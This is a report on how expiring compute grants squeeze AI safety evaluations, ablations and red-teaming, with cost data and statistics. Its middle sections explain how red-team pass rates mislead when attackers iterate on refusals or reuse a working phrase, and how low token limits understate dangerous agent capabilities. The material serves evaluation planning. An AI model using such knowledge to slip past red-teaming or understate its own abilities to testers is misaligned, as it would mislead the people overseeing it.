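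Unlike other agencies, the Department of Justice has been allowed since 1992 to roll over unused money, up to 4% of its annual appropriations, and spend it on IT and related projects. It spent 3.4% of its yearly IT total in the last week of the year, compared with 9.3% for everything else, where it behaved much like other agencies. This is the most persuasive part of the study because the same department, with the same managers, rushed to spend only the money that expired. The evidence on quality is much thinner, because only one of the department's 15 IT projects came from the last week. That project received the highest rating of the 15.

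Liebman and Mahoney then used a model of agency spending to estimate what rollover would be worth elsewhere. The working-paper version, Liebman and Mahoney (2013), puts the gain at up to 13%. According to NBER, this means Congress could give an agency 87 cents for every dollar and get the same value as before. Agencies would keep 90% of the benefit if they could roll money over only half the time, or only for three months. These figures are calculations, not observations of agencies whose rules changed. Chicago Booth Review also reports that officials who can roll money over may put off spending it, and carry-over of computing hours could have the same drawback.

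The study suggests that a compute team with hours left would have a busy last week and do less valuable work. That would be fairly good for safety checks, since a hasty extra evaluation is usually better than none. But money is easier to spend late than compute is to use. An official can commit millions of dollars in an afternoon by signing a contract, while 250 GPUs can use only 6,000 GPU-hours a day. A team that has fallen months behind can't catch up in a week, and most of its remaining hours will expire.

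The study also concerns agencies that had money left, so it offers little guidance about a team whose training has used up its whole allocation, as in the table above. Software testing is a closer comparison, because the tests also come late, the release date is often fixed and the earlier work overruns.

### Software testers at the end of the schedule

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviews 102 papers. Of those about a single phase of development, the largest group covers quality assurance, which includes testing. The review suggests this is because quality assurance comes last before a release. It also describes a project whose internal dates slipped while the final deadline stayed fixed. The pressure on the remaining work grew, as the formula would predict.

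Martinez Montes and colleagues interviewed testers in industries such as aviation, healthcare and banking. When a customer or manager changed the requirements late, some existing tests became useless and testers had less time to write new ones, because the release date rarely moved. They described keeping the "must-pass" tests and postponing edge cases (unusual inputs or situations) and exploratory testing, in which the tester looks for problems without a fixed script. The nearest equivalent to exploratory testing in AI is open-ended red-teaming. A team that cut its checks the same way would keep the standard benchmarks that readers expect and lose the work most likely to find something new.

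The interviews covered only sixteen people, and the interviewers asked them directly how frustration had affected what they tested first. Still, other researchers have found the same habit by different means. In a survey of 226 people, covered in a review by Kuutila and colleagues, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing software, more than named any other obstacle. Rahmandad and Weiss, also covered in the review, concluded from interviews that developers under pressure work harder but start to leave out code reviews and unit tests, which check small pieces of a program one at a time. Verner and colleagues studied project failures and traced the omission of quality assurance to aggressive delivery dates in six of eight projects. Because they set out to study failures, their results don't show how many successful projects also omitted quality assurance.

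Extra staff may not be enough to prevent cuts. When the Firefox browser moved to more frequent releases, the project had to hire more testers and also reduce its regression testing, which repeats old tests to check whether new code has broken anything. *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) gives this as an example of how rapid releases can increase time pressure.

Not every project gets worse near a deadline, however. In *Racing Against the Clock*, Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia (2025) followed eight open-source projects through 371 scheduled releases, using a program to estimate how long it would take to fix the poorly written parts of the code. In some projects the estimate rose before more than half of the releases, while in others it stayed about the same. The estimate covers the code and not the testing, so a project where it stayed steady might still have skipped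 tests. Unlike a team whose grant is about to end, developers on these projects can also leave unfinished work for the next release. Jenkins, one of the eight, releases every Tuesday, so its developers can hold back an unfinished change for a week.

### When pressure helps

Testers with less time don't necessarily do a worse job. Mäntylä and colleagues asked 54 students to look for defects in written specifications for a cash machine and a web shop, and to write test cases for them. Most students worked once with time pressure and once without. To create the pressure, the researchers multiplied each student's score by a factor that fell steadily from 1.8 for someone who finished in five minutes to 0.2 for someone who took 85.

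Under pressure, the students found 5.90 defects an hour, compared with 4.32 without it. They found slightly fewer per session (4.32 against 4.77), but the difference was not statistically significant, and their test cases were just as good. Students who spent longer found more, so the researchers concluded that pressure reduces the number of defects found only because people use less time. The experiment did not find that time pressure lowers the quality of test work, although Martinez Montes and colleagues cite it as proof of this.

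In an earlier experiment with a larger difference in working time, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012, *More Testers*) had 130 students test software by hand, some in a two-hour slot and others for as long as they liked. On the same set of features, the two-hour testers found an average of 7.58 defects each, while the others found 11.28 in an average of 9.87 hours. The two-hour testers therefore found about two thirds as many defects in a fifth of the time. Five two-hour testers together found 19.32 defects in ten hours of work, after duplicates were removed, which was 71% more than one tester without a time limit found. Mäntylä and colleagues later acknowledged that the two groups worked in different settings, so the comparison is rough.

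If AI evaluations have similar diminishing returns, the team that loses 35% of its checks loses less than 35% of what it would have learned, and the biggest loss comes from going from a few checks to none. But many of the defects in the experiment appeared in only one or two students' reports. A shorter test is most likely to miss rare failures, which may matter most in safety work.

Other research also generally finds that some pressure speeds people up. Of the quantitative studies that Kuutila and colleagues compared, nine found that small or moderate pressure improved efficiency and two found that it reduced efficiency. In two of the nine, the benefit reversed when the pressure was too great. Nine studies found lower quality under pressure and three found the opposite, though two of those three had very weak statistical support. The reviewers suspect, as the student experiment suggests,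 that quality falls because people have or use less time.

Time pressure can also cause some kinds of mistake more than others. Developers at one telecoms company in the review blamed it for 40% of all defects, but for 70% of those in algorithms and only 17% of those where a function was missing or wrong. An algorithmic mistake in evaluation code could be hard to notice, because the program would still finish and print a score. In *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias*, 42 graduate students wrote far more tests that confirmed what the specification promised than tests that might contradict it, but according to Edbert and colleagues, time pressure did not notably strengthen this tendency.

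The efficiency gains come from people working faster, so they should carry over to people who invent attacks on a model or read through its answers. But an ablation that needs 20,000 GPU-hours at the start of an allocation will still need 20,000 at the end. At most, a hurried team can choose more carefully what to run, for example by dropping near-duplicate questions or running the most informative ablation first. The students also had little at stake, since the whole exercise was worth 3.6% of the course points, whereas a team about to lose its cluster may be under more pressure than is useful.

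Austin used a theoretical model to argue that managers should set aggressive deadlines and let people miss them. If everyone expects to be late, nobody has to take shortcuts to look punctual. Basten and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments, one with real programming tasks, and Edbert and colleagues report that quality was higher when unrealistic deadlines were more likely. Austin's advice doesn't help with an expiring allocation, because a team can't keep using the compute after the end date.

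### Checks that go ahead in a hurry

A team can run all its planned checks and still run them badly. The formula would show no loss, because a rushed evaluation with a mistake counts the same as a careful one.

Drug regulators face this problem because their deadlines apply to the safety review itself. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration cluster just before the official deadline for a decision. Drugs approved in that period had more safety problems later, including severe warnings and withdrawals from the market. Deadlines may not be the whole cause. A difficult drug takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be undecided when the deadline arrives, and it may also be more dangerous.

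*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found a similar pattern around dates that have no legal force. In many countries, approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. The December surges account for about 20% of approvals, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). Drugs approved in these periods had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the link was strongest for those regulators had rushed most. The difficulty of the drugs is a less obvious explanation here, because a drug doesn't become riskier in December, although companies might time their applications in ways that affect the result.

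A regulator short of time still has to approve the drug, reject it or ask for more information, but an AI team under the same pressure could skip a safety test without recording any decision. If the team does run the test and gets odd results on the last afternoon of its allocation, it has no machines the next morning to find out whether the fault is in the model or the test.

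## How much compute do safety checks need, and what is lost when they get less?

In the example of a million-hour allocation, 100,000 GPU-hours were reserved for safety checks. Real needs range from a few GPU-hours to more than 100,000, depending mostly on whether the team plans ablations. Ablations need more compute because they usually require retraining a model, while evaluations only require running one.

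### Ablations and the main run

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* is one of the most detailed public accounts of training a language model. It explains how the company trained SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 384 H100 GPUs for about a month, and it itemises the compute used.

| Work on SmolLM3 | GPU-hours | Relative to main run |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 276,480 | 100% |
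| Ablations for the main stage | 69,120 | 25% |
| Ablations for later stages | 46,080 | 17% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 17% |

The ablations took 42% as much compute as the main run if the first set lasted 15 days, or 50% if it lasted 20. The guide gives both durations. The team ran more than 100 ablations, averaging under 1,200 GPU-hours each, to choose the model's design and training data. It judged the results mainly on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so we can infer little about safety work from these figures. The ablations also came before or during training, so an overrun in the last week would have displaced few of them.

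The accounts don't list evaluations separately. The team kept a spare machine in case another failed, and ran evaluations or development jobs on it in the meantime. A machine with eight GPUs supplies 5,760 GPU-hours in a month, about 2% of what the main run used.

The compute an ablation needs depends heavily on the size of the model. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, reports that a single training run took 0.2 GPU-hours for a model with 30 million parameters, 233 for one with 1 billion, and about 1,700 for one with 4 billion. The larger models also trained on more text. The safety ablations by Tice and colleagues used far more compute, at about 20,000 GPU-hours each.

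The experiments described in *LinMix* used about 34,000 GPU-hours, but the whole project used about 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs. A team that budgeted only for the experiments it planned to publish would have had a third less compute than it needed.

### Evaluations of a finished model

An ordinary question-and-answer evaluation takes little compute compared with training. In *GISTBench* (2026), which tests how well models infer people's interests, evaluating one model with 8 billion parameters took 162 H100-hours. Generating the model's answers took 54 of those hours, and grading them with a larger model took the other 108. The total is 0.06% of the compute used for SmolLM3's main training run. It would cost between $320 and $490 at the $2 to $3 per H100-hour that specialist cloud companies charged in May 2026.

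Broader suites need more compute. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the 42 scenarios of HELM, a Stanford suite from 2022, took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours for each open model. The top figure is only 1.5% of the GPU-hours used in SmolLM3's main run, which is consistent with data from the Kalos cluster in Shanghai, where evaluation used 0.8% of GPU time.

Repeating the tests can make this share much larger. The research group EleutherAI published 2,464 checkpoints of its Pythia models so that others could study how models change during training. Running a full set of tests on every checkpoint of a small model can take more compute than training the model. In *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026), a project on small language models, the final evaluation took 77.5 GPU-hours and three stages of training took 277.7. The ratio of 28% is only a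 rough guide, because the two totals cover different kinds of work and the second leaves out earlier training.

Evaluating a large model may affect the schedule more than the total compute used. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2, a non-profit research institute, trained an open model with 32 billion parameters in about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. In one stage near the end, the team trained four versions in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating them, merging them and confirming the result. Those 12 hours would have used only 0.9% of the total GPU-hours even if they had occupied the whole cluster, but they took up a quarter of the stage's time. A team whose allocation ended at hour 40 would have had four trained models and little idea which was best.

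Ettinger and colleagues add that evaluation takes a larger share of compute in these later stages, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

### Tests of agents

Tests of agents cost more because an agent works through each task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, or $1.84 an attempt. The average cost per evaluation ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to more than $450 on the most expensive.

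Kapoor and colleagues also skipped testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, because they estimated it would cost about $20,000. They tested a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4, instead. No allocation was about to expire, but the case shows that researchers sometimes drop evaluations to stay within a budget, and that the most expensive model can go untested.

The leaderboard's figures need some caution. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found three errors in the leaderboard, which the maintainers confirmed. The paper also warns that when software counts a model call twice, the resulting price still looks plausible.

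Newer and harder tests cost much more per attempt. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn advanced mathematics into a form a computer can check, spent $125,606 on 3,069 attempts, or about $41 each. Unsuccessful attempts took 61.8% of the money, and the 59 tasks that none of the nine models solved took nearly a quarter of the total. If tests of dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, the reassuring result, in which the model tries for a long time and fails, is the most expensive to obtain.

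Some agent tests need GPUs of their own because the agent has to train models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts one pass through RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks, at 56 to 336 H100-hours. MLE-Bench, which uses 75 machine-learning competitions, needs 1,800 hours on a cheaper GPU. In early 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy sought better safety tests for abilities including automating AI research.

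Testing agents often takes both money and GPU time. Running nine agents on the 222 tasks of *Video2World* (2026), which asks them to build interactive simulations from videos, would take about $9,700 in payments to model providers and only 286 GPU-hours. A team that tests other companies' models this way can't cover most of the cost with a GPU allocation, so the allocation's end date hardly affects it. A team that tests its own model on its own GPUs needs GPU-hours for the whole test.

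Calendar time depends on how many attempts can run at once. The attempts in the *Video2World* tests took agents 1,044 hours in total, which would be more than six weeks if they ran one after another, but the longest recorded attempt took 164 minutes. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of rented virtual machines to cut their evaluations from weeks to hours.

### Red-teaming, people and access

Red-teaming has no standard size, so the compute it needs depends on the kind of attack and the number of attempts. Attacks that retrain the model can take little compute. Ai2 trained its 7-billion-parameter model at 7,700 tokens a second on each GPU. At that speed, the 300-million-token attack by O'Brien and colleagues would take about 11 GPU-hours, and trying 100 different settings would take about 1,100.

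Automated attacks on an agent cost about as much as other agent tests of the same length. 3,000 attempts would cost about $5,500 at the leaderboard's average of $1.84, and about $123,000 at the *AutoformBench* average.

When people carry out the attacks, their time is usually the limit. If each attempt takes a tester ten minutes, 3,000 attempts take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks for one person. Staff time also limits automated tests. Before Kapoor and colleagues wrote shared software to help, setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week.

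Outside testers may also lack enough access to the model. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), researchers describe sharing one connection to an unreleased model with other testers and quickly reaching its usage cap. An allocation on a public supercomputer would not remove that cap. Some tests also require expensive information. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that making a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

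An expiring allocation threatens some checks much more than others. It can stop a large ablation, or a test that the team runs on its own model and cluster. Human red-teamers and outside testers need relatively few GPUs to keep the model online, but they also need days or weeks to work.

### Fewer questions

A shorter evaluation gives a less precise score. If a model gives the harmful answer to a share p of n questions, the standard error of that share is:

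standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model's true rate of harmful choices usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured rate. Suppose a model picks the harmful action on 45% of 4,000 questions. The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 4,000), or 0.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.5 points. If the team has time for only 400 questions, the margin grows to 4.9 points. Cutting 90% of the questions makes the margin about three times wider because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

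Larger effects can be detected with fewer questions. Tice and colleagues saw a rise from 45% to 51% after adding examples of bad AI behaviour. With 4,000 questions for each model, that rise would be more than five standard errors of the difference. With 400 questions, it would be 1.7 standard errors, which chance could plausibly explain. The fall from 45% to 9% with examples of good behaviour would be clear even with 40 questions.

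The formula assumes the questions are independent. A team learns less from ten questions about one scenario than from ten about different scenarios, so the real error can be larger. But comparing two models question by question on the same test usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference than the formula implies.

Choosing test questions carefully can save much more compute than cutting them at random. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes research that reduced the compute for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Another project cut a 14,000-question test of general knowledge to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. For tests of agents, the best method in the article reduces compute by only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

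These methods work less well for safety checks than for leaderboards. They keep the questions that best separate existing models and drop those that nearly every model gets right. A question that every earlier model answered safely does not help rank those models, but a new model may still fail it.

Agents add another source of error, because the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The article cites a customer-service test on which performance fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when an agent had to succeed eight times. Running every task eight times would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000. A team short of time is likely to run each task once, and will then know little about how consistently its model behaves.

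### When no attack succeeds

The standard error is no use when red-teamers find no failures, because the formula gives zero however few attempts they made. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level.

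If 3,000 attempts to get a harmful response all fail, the model's rate of harmful responses is probably below 0.1%. If only 300 attempts are made and all fail, the rate is probably below 1%. In a million similar requests, those limits allow up to 1,000 and 10,000 harmful responses respectively. Cutting 90% of the attempts therefore makes the limit ten times weaker, whereas the same cut made the evaluation score only about three times less precise. Showing that a model is very reliable takes many tests for the same reason. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring which tasks a model completes 99% of the time would need many more tasks than its present tests contain.

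The rule holds only if each attempt is drawn independently from the same set of possible attacks. Real attackers read the model's refusal, change the wording and try again, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first. An attacker who finds a phrase that works can also use it every time, and a failure rate that was below 0.1% across random attempts could then approach 100%.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much feedback can help. Models submitted repeated answers to difficult academic questions, and the repeated attempts raised their success rate by 9.3 percentage points when they weren't told whether they were right and by 25.2 points when they were. Someone attacking a chatbot normally gets this kind of feedback, because the reply shows whether the attack worked.

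Attempts can also be too similar to count separately. Suppose a red team makes 3,000 attempts by taking 30 ideas and rewording each one 100 times. If all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has really made 30 attempts, and the bound is about 10% of such ideas instead of 0.1%. The way the team shortens the test then matters more than how much it cuts. Keeping all 30 ideas with ten rewordings each loses very little. Keeping three ideas with 100 rewordings each also leaves 300 attempts, but a failure rate as high as 63% would still fit the result. (With so few attempts the shortcut 3/n no longer works, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

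Even 30 ideas may not include the one that matters. A different kind of attack worked better than retraining against the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, and running more retraining attacks would not have revealed this.

### A low limit on what an agent may use

A test of a dangerous ability can also go wrong because the agent runs out of compute. Testers normally limit the number of tokens an agent may use on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its 2026 article *More compute, more capability* reports what happens when testers raise that limit.

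The institute measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes 80% of the time. On the institute's cybersecurity tasks, the most advanced models had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The agent solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. No model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

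A low compute limit affects the longest tasks most. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the compute an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, so a low limit cuts off the work that most resembles a serious attack. It can also make progress look slower. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra compute.

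McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five public benchmarks outside cybersecurity, and the benefit of a higher limit varied widely.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
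| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small because the usual limits, which are taken from the upper end of published practice, are already high. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two tests when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it is based on only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

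Other studies also found that more compute often helps, but not on every task. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, with smaller gains towards the end. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defending against attacks. Kapoor and colleagues found that asking a model to reason harder failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, although that setting changes how much a model thinks at each step, not the overall limit.

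Lowering the token limit per task is more dangerous than dropping tasks, though it is a tempting way for a team near its end date to finish on time. Running fewer tasks makes the score noisier, and the standard error shows by how much. A low limit biases the score downward, making the model look less capable, and the standard error doesn't include that bias. With a billion tokens, a team can run 400 tasks at a limit of 2.5 million or 20 tasks at 50 million. The first option gives a precise estimate of what the model can do at the low limit, while the second gives a rough estimate, with a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, of what it can do at the high one. The second is more useful if the concern is a well-funded attacker. A team can also run every task at the low limit and then continue only those the agent failed.

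*EarlyEval* (2026) also saves compute by using software to predict whether an attempt will succeed and stopping it early if the answer seems clear. This greatly reduced the number of steps on three agent benchmarks while largely preserving each agent's score. In tests for dangerous abilities, however, the method could miss a success. If newer models succeed late on tasks where older ones gave up, a predictor trained on older models might stop those attempts too soon.

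### Two changes at once

A team that skips an ablation may be unable to explain its model's score. Suppose a team removes dangerous text from its training data and also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The share of harmful answers falls from 20% to 8%, but the two changes are confounded, so the team can't tell how much each contributed. Two more runs, each with only one of the changes, would separate their effects.

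| Model | Harmful answers if filtering did the work | Harmful answers if refusal training did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 20% | 20% |
| Filtering only | 9% | 19% |
| Refusal training only | 19% | 9% |
| Both changes | 8% | 8% |

A team that ran only the first and last models would get 20% and 8% in either case. It might then try to save money on its next model by dropping the change that worked. Crediting the wrong change could also lead the team to misjudge how easily an attacker can undo the present model's protection, because filtering resisted hostile retraining far better than earlier protections in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. Each change might also do little without the other, and the team would again need all four runs to discover that.

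The four models would take 80,000 GPU-hours, at 20,000 per run. Dropping the two middle runs would halve that but remove all the information about cause.

Hugging Face ran into confounding when SmolLM3's main run slowed sharply within hours of starting. Since the ablations, the dataset had become much larger, the run had many more steps, and the hardware might have deteriorated under load. The team first suspected the hardware and found that the storage system could not hold the full dataset. Moving the data helped, but the slowdowns continued. They also appeared on every machine the team tested alone, which ruled out faulty hardware. Shorter runs had smaller slowdowns, which led the team to a flaw in the data-loading software. The larger dataset and the higher step count had both caused slowdowns, and the team found the second cause only by varying one thing at a time.

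Model developers have often skipped this kind of comparison. A 2023 survey of language model research noted that many papers did not vary one factor at a time, probably because of the cost. For instance, the developers of Google's PaLM suspected that it beat GPT-3 on many tasks because of better training text, but they had not run the ablations to confirm it.

Some newer reports do much better. Hugging Face advises readers to change one thing at a time, then combine the changes that worked and test again. The *LinMix* project used about 6,600 GPU-hours to train more than 7,000 tiny models and compare data mixtures. Ai2 developed its methods on models with at most 7 billion parameters before applying them to its 32-billion-parameter model. But these are open projects that chose to publish their methods, and most of their comparisons measure the model's capabilities.

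Ablations on small models also have limits. In Hugging Face's experience, researchers can rule out a change for a large model if it hurts a small one, but they can't assume that an improvement will carry over. Very small models also score no better than chance on some tests of mathematics and code, so researchers can't use them to find out which training data helps. Safety research probably has the same problem, because a model too weak to carry out a deception over a long task can't be used to find which part of the training made deception more likely.

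### Which cuts cost least

The 10% overrun in the earlier example left the team 35,000 GPU-hours short. Dropping two large ablations would cover the whole shortfall, whereas dropping an evaluation that takes 162 hours would barely reduce it. The ranking below starts with the cuts that free the most compute relative to the information lost.

| Rank | Cut | Compute saved | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
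| 1 | Two of four ablation runs at 20,000 GPU-hours each | 40,000 GPU-hours | Which change made the model safer |
| 2 | 90 of every 100 rewordings of an attack | About 90% of that red-teaming | Little, if the versions succeed or fail together |
| 3 | 90% of a 4,000-question evaluation | About 146 GPU-hours, if the full test takes 162 | Small differences, as the margin grows from 1.5 to 4.9 points |
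| 4 | An agent's limit, from 50 million to 2.5 million tokens | Up to 95% of the tokens | Ability on long tasks, with an apparent horizon of 2 hours instead of 14 |
| 5 | 27 of 30 attack ideas | About 90% of that red-teaming | Nearly all knowledge of how the model handles other attacks |

Ablations come first in the order of cuts because the team can still test the finished model without them. The team loses an explanation of the model's behaviour, which matters more for the next model than for a decision about this one. The order would be different for a project like that of Tice and colleagues, which set out to learn what the training text does. Running the ablations on a smaller model loses less than dropping them, if the smaller model can show the behaviour.

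The second and fifth cuts save the same amount of compute, so a team has no reason to choose the fifth unless it lacks the staff time to invent attacks. The first few hundred attempts are the most valuable. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the bound falls to 1%, and another 2,700 failures lower it by only 0.9 percentage points.

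## What did teams with fixed compute grants run, and what did they leave out?

A few teams have published enough about their grants to show which work they cut. Five of them trained language models on public or publicly funded machines between 2022 and 2026. None says it dropped a safety check because it ran out of compute hours or time, though some give cost or time as the reason for leaving out other work.

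The oldest of the five models, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters and handles 46 human languages. BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, trained it on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). LLM-jp-3 172B, from the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo, and PLaMo-100B, from the company Preferred Elements, had support from GENIAC, a programme in which Japan's economy ministry and the funding agency NEDO provide computing time to AI developers. The newer cases are Lucie 7B, which a French consortium also trained on Jean Zay, and a model with 208 billion parameters from NICT, Japan's national institute for communications research. BLOOM and the two GENIAC models are far behind current systems and are included only to show how teams used their grants.

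| Model | Award and end date | Compute used | Safety checks reported | Left out | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 18 weeks, 1,161,216 A100-hours | 1,082,990 hours | Bias test in two languages | Bias tests in 44 languages | Little test material exists |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | GENIAC, to 15 August 2024, then a second grant | 0.4 of 1.35 trillion planned tokens by the end date | 181 safety questions | Early comparison of one optimiser setting | None |
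| PLaMo-100B | GENIAC, February to May 2024 | About three months of pretraining | None | Repeat run without two stabilising methods | Too costly |
| Lucie 7B | About three months on Jean Zay | 574,564 H100-hours | None in its environmental assessment | Not stated | None |
| NICT 208B | ABCI, a Japanese public machine, to 30 March 2026 | Not stated | None in the public summary | Not stated | None |

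### BLOOM's margin

*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang et al., 2022) describes how BigScience planned to use its compute grant. The team had 52 machines with eight A100s each for 18 weeks. It kept four machines as spares, which left 384 GPUs for 3,024 hours, or 1,161,216 GPU-hours. At the speed the team expected, that came to 4,838 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day). The team budgeted 4,500 of these for the training run. It described the remainder as a safety margin of about 10% for downtime and slow phases of training, but the remainder is 7% of the total. The calculation sets aside no compute for evaluations or red-teaming.

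Training stayed close to the plan. One or two GPUs failed in a typical week, but spare machines took over automatically, and the team saved a checkpoint every three hours. The worst stoppages, from a software bug and a shortage of disk space, lasted five to ten hours. BigScience finished after using 1,082,990 GPU-hours, or 93% of the award. The remaining 78,000 or so would have run 384 GPUs for eight and a half days.

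The team also trained for longer than it had planned. Its dataset held about 341 billion tokens, but it trained on another 25 billion tokens of repeated data, citing new research published during the run on how much text large models need. Judging by their share of the total, the extra tokens took about 74,000 GPU-hours. At the speed the team expected from its GPUs, that would have been enough for about 30 more ablations like those it had run beforehand on 1.3-billion-parameter models.

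There is little reason to think that the training on repeated text displaced safety checks. A budget of 4,500 petaflop-days is enough to train a model of BLOOM's size on about 368 billion tokens, and the team stopped at 366 billion, so the repeated text used hours that the plan had already given to training. The team had also set its training schedule for 410 billion tokens in case it had compute to spare, which allowed it to continue past the end of the dataset without starting again.

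### BLOOM's safety tests

The bias test used 1,677 pairs of sentences in English and French. One sentence in each pair states a stereotype, such as "Women can't drive", and the other makes the same statement about a different group. The researchers asked BLOOM which sentence was more likely or realistic. A model with no preference would pick the stereotype half the time, and BLOOM picked it 49.8% of the time in English and 50.6% in French. The highest rate for any category in either language was 53.8%, for religion in English.

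Le Scao, Fan and colleagues call their study of bias in BLOOM preliminary. Other researchers designed the original test for a different type of model, so the earlier work to validate it does not automatically apply to BLOOM. The team adds that a stronger assessment would also use other measures of bias and cover all of the model's languages. More GPU-hours would not have solved the language problem because, as the team notes, very little material exists for testing bias in many languages.

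Some of the other safety results came from Stanford researchers outside the team, who ran their HELM suite on BLOOM and found it slightly more toxic in English than the average model, about average for bias and among the best for fairness. In the BLOOM paper, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues describe no red-teaming.

Limited compute did affect the tests of what the model could do. The team left out part of SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tasks, because the omitted tasks needed about ten times as much compute as all the others combined. It also wrote prompts for many tasks but left those tasks out of the paper for lack of resources. CoreWeave, a cloud company, and EleutherAI donated the compute for many of the evaluations that the team ran. Those evaluations did not depend on the French allocation, so its end date did not limit them.

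The clearest admission that time ran short concerns BigScience's training data. The project wanted to set up an international organisation to govern the text on behalf of the people who wrote or owned it, but could not fully do so in the "comparatively short time" before training began. The deadline was the start of the run, which the team may have found hard to postpone because the machines were booked for 18 weeks.

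BLOOM's final run accounted for about 37% of the project's estimated carbon emissions. The other 63% came from work such as earlier training runs and evaluations. If emissions are even a rough guide to compute, BigScience used more compute on this other work than on the final run, so it did not neglect experiments. But the ablations in its planning paper compared training data and model designs by their scores on 27 tests of ability, none of which measured safety.

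Despite these experiments, the team made one choice for the final model without a clean comparison. Trial runs at 104 billion parameters had been unstable, so the team added an extra normalisation step, which rescales the numbers entering the model's first layer. An ablation on small models showed that the step lowered the average score from 43.5% to 42.2%, and the team accepted the loss for stability. But the trial runs had also used a number format that researchers later blamed for many such instabilities, and the final run used a better one. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the new format may have made the extra step unnecessary.

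### LLM-jp-3 172B and one wrong setting

NII's compute allocation ended long before it finished training. Its GENIAC period began on 15 April 2024, according to Suzuki's (2024) talk on pretraining, *大規模言語モデルの事前学習*, and ended on 15 August, according to NEDO's summary of the project's results, *オープンかつ日本語に強いGPT-3級大規模言語モデルの構築・事業成果概要*. NII had planned to train on 1.35 trillion tokens in that time and had completed about 0.4 trillion, or 30%. It had meanwhile enlarged the training set to 2.1 trillion tokens.

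A second funder allowed NII to finish training. NII's *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters* reports that the rest of the training ran on a commercial cloud, with a grant from Japan's education ministry. Training ended on 13 December. Without that grant, NII would have had a partly trained model in August and, under the overrun formula, no hours for checks.

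Part of the delay came from a single number. The algorithm that NII used to adjust the model's parameters, AdamW, changes each one by roughly this amount at every step:

change = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

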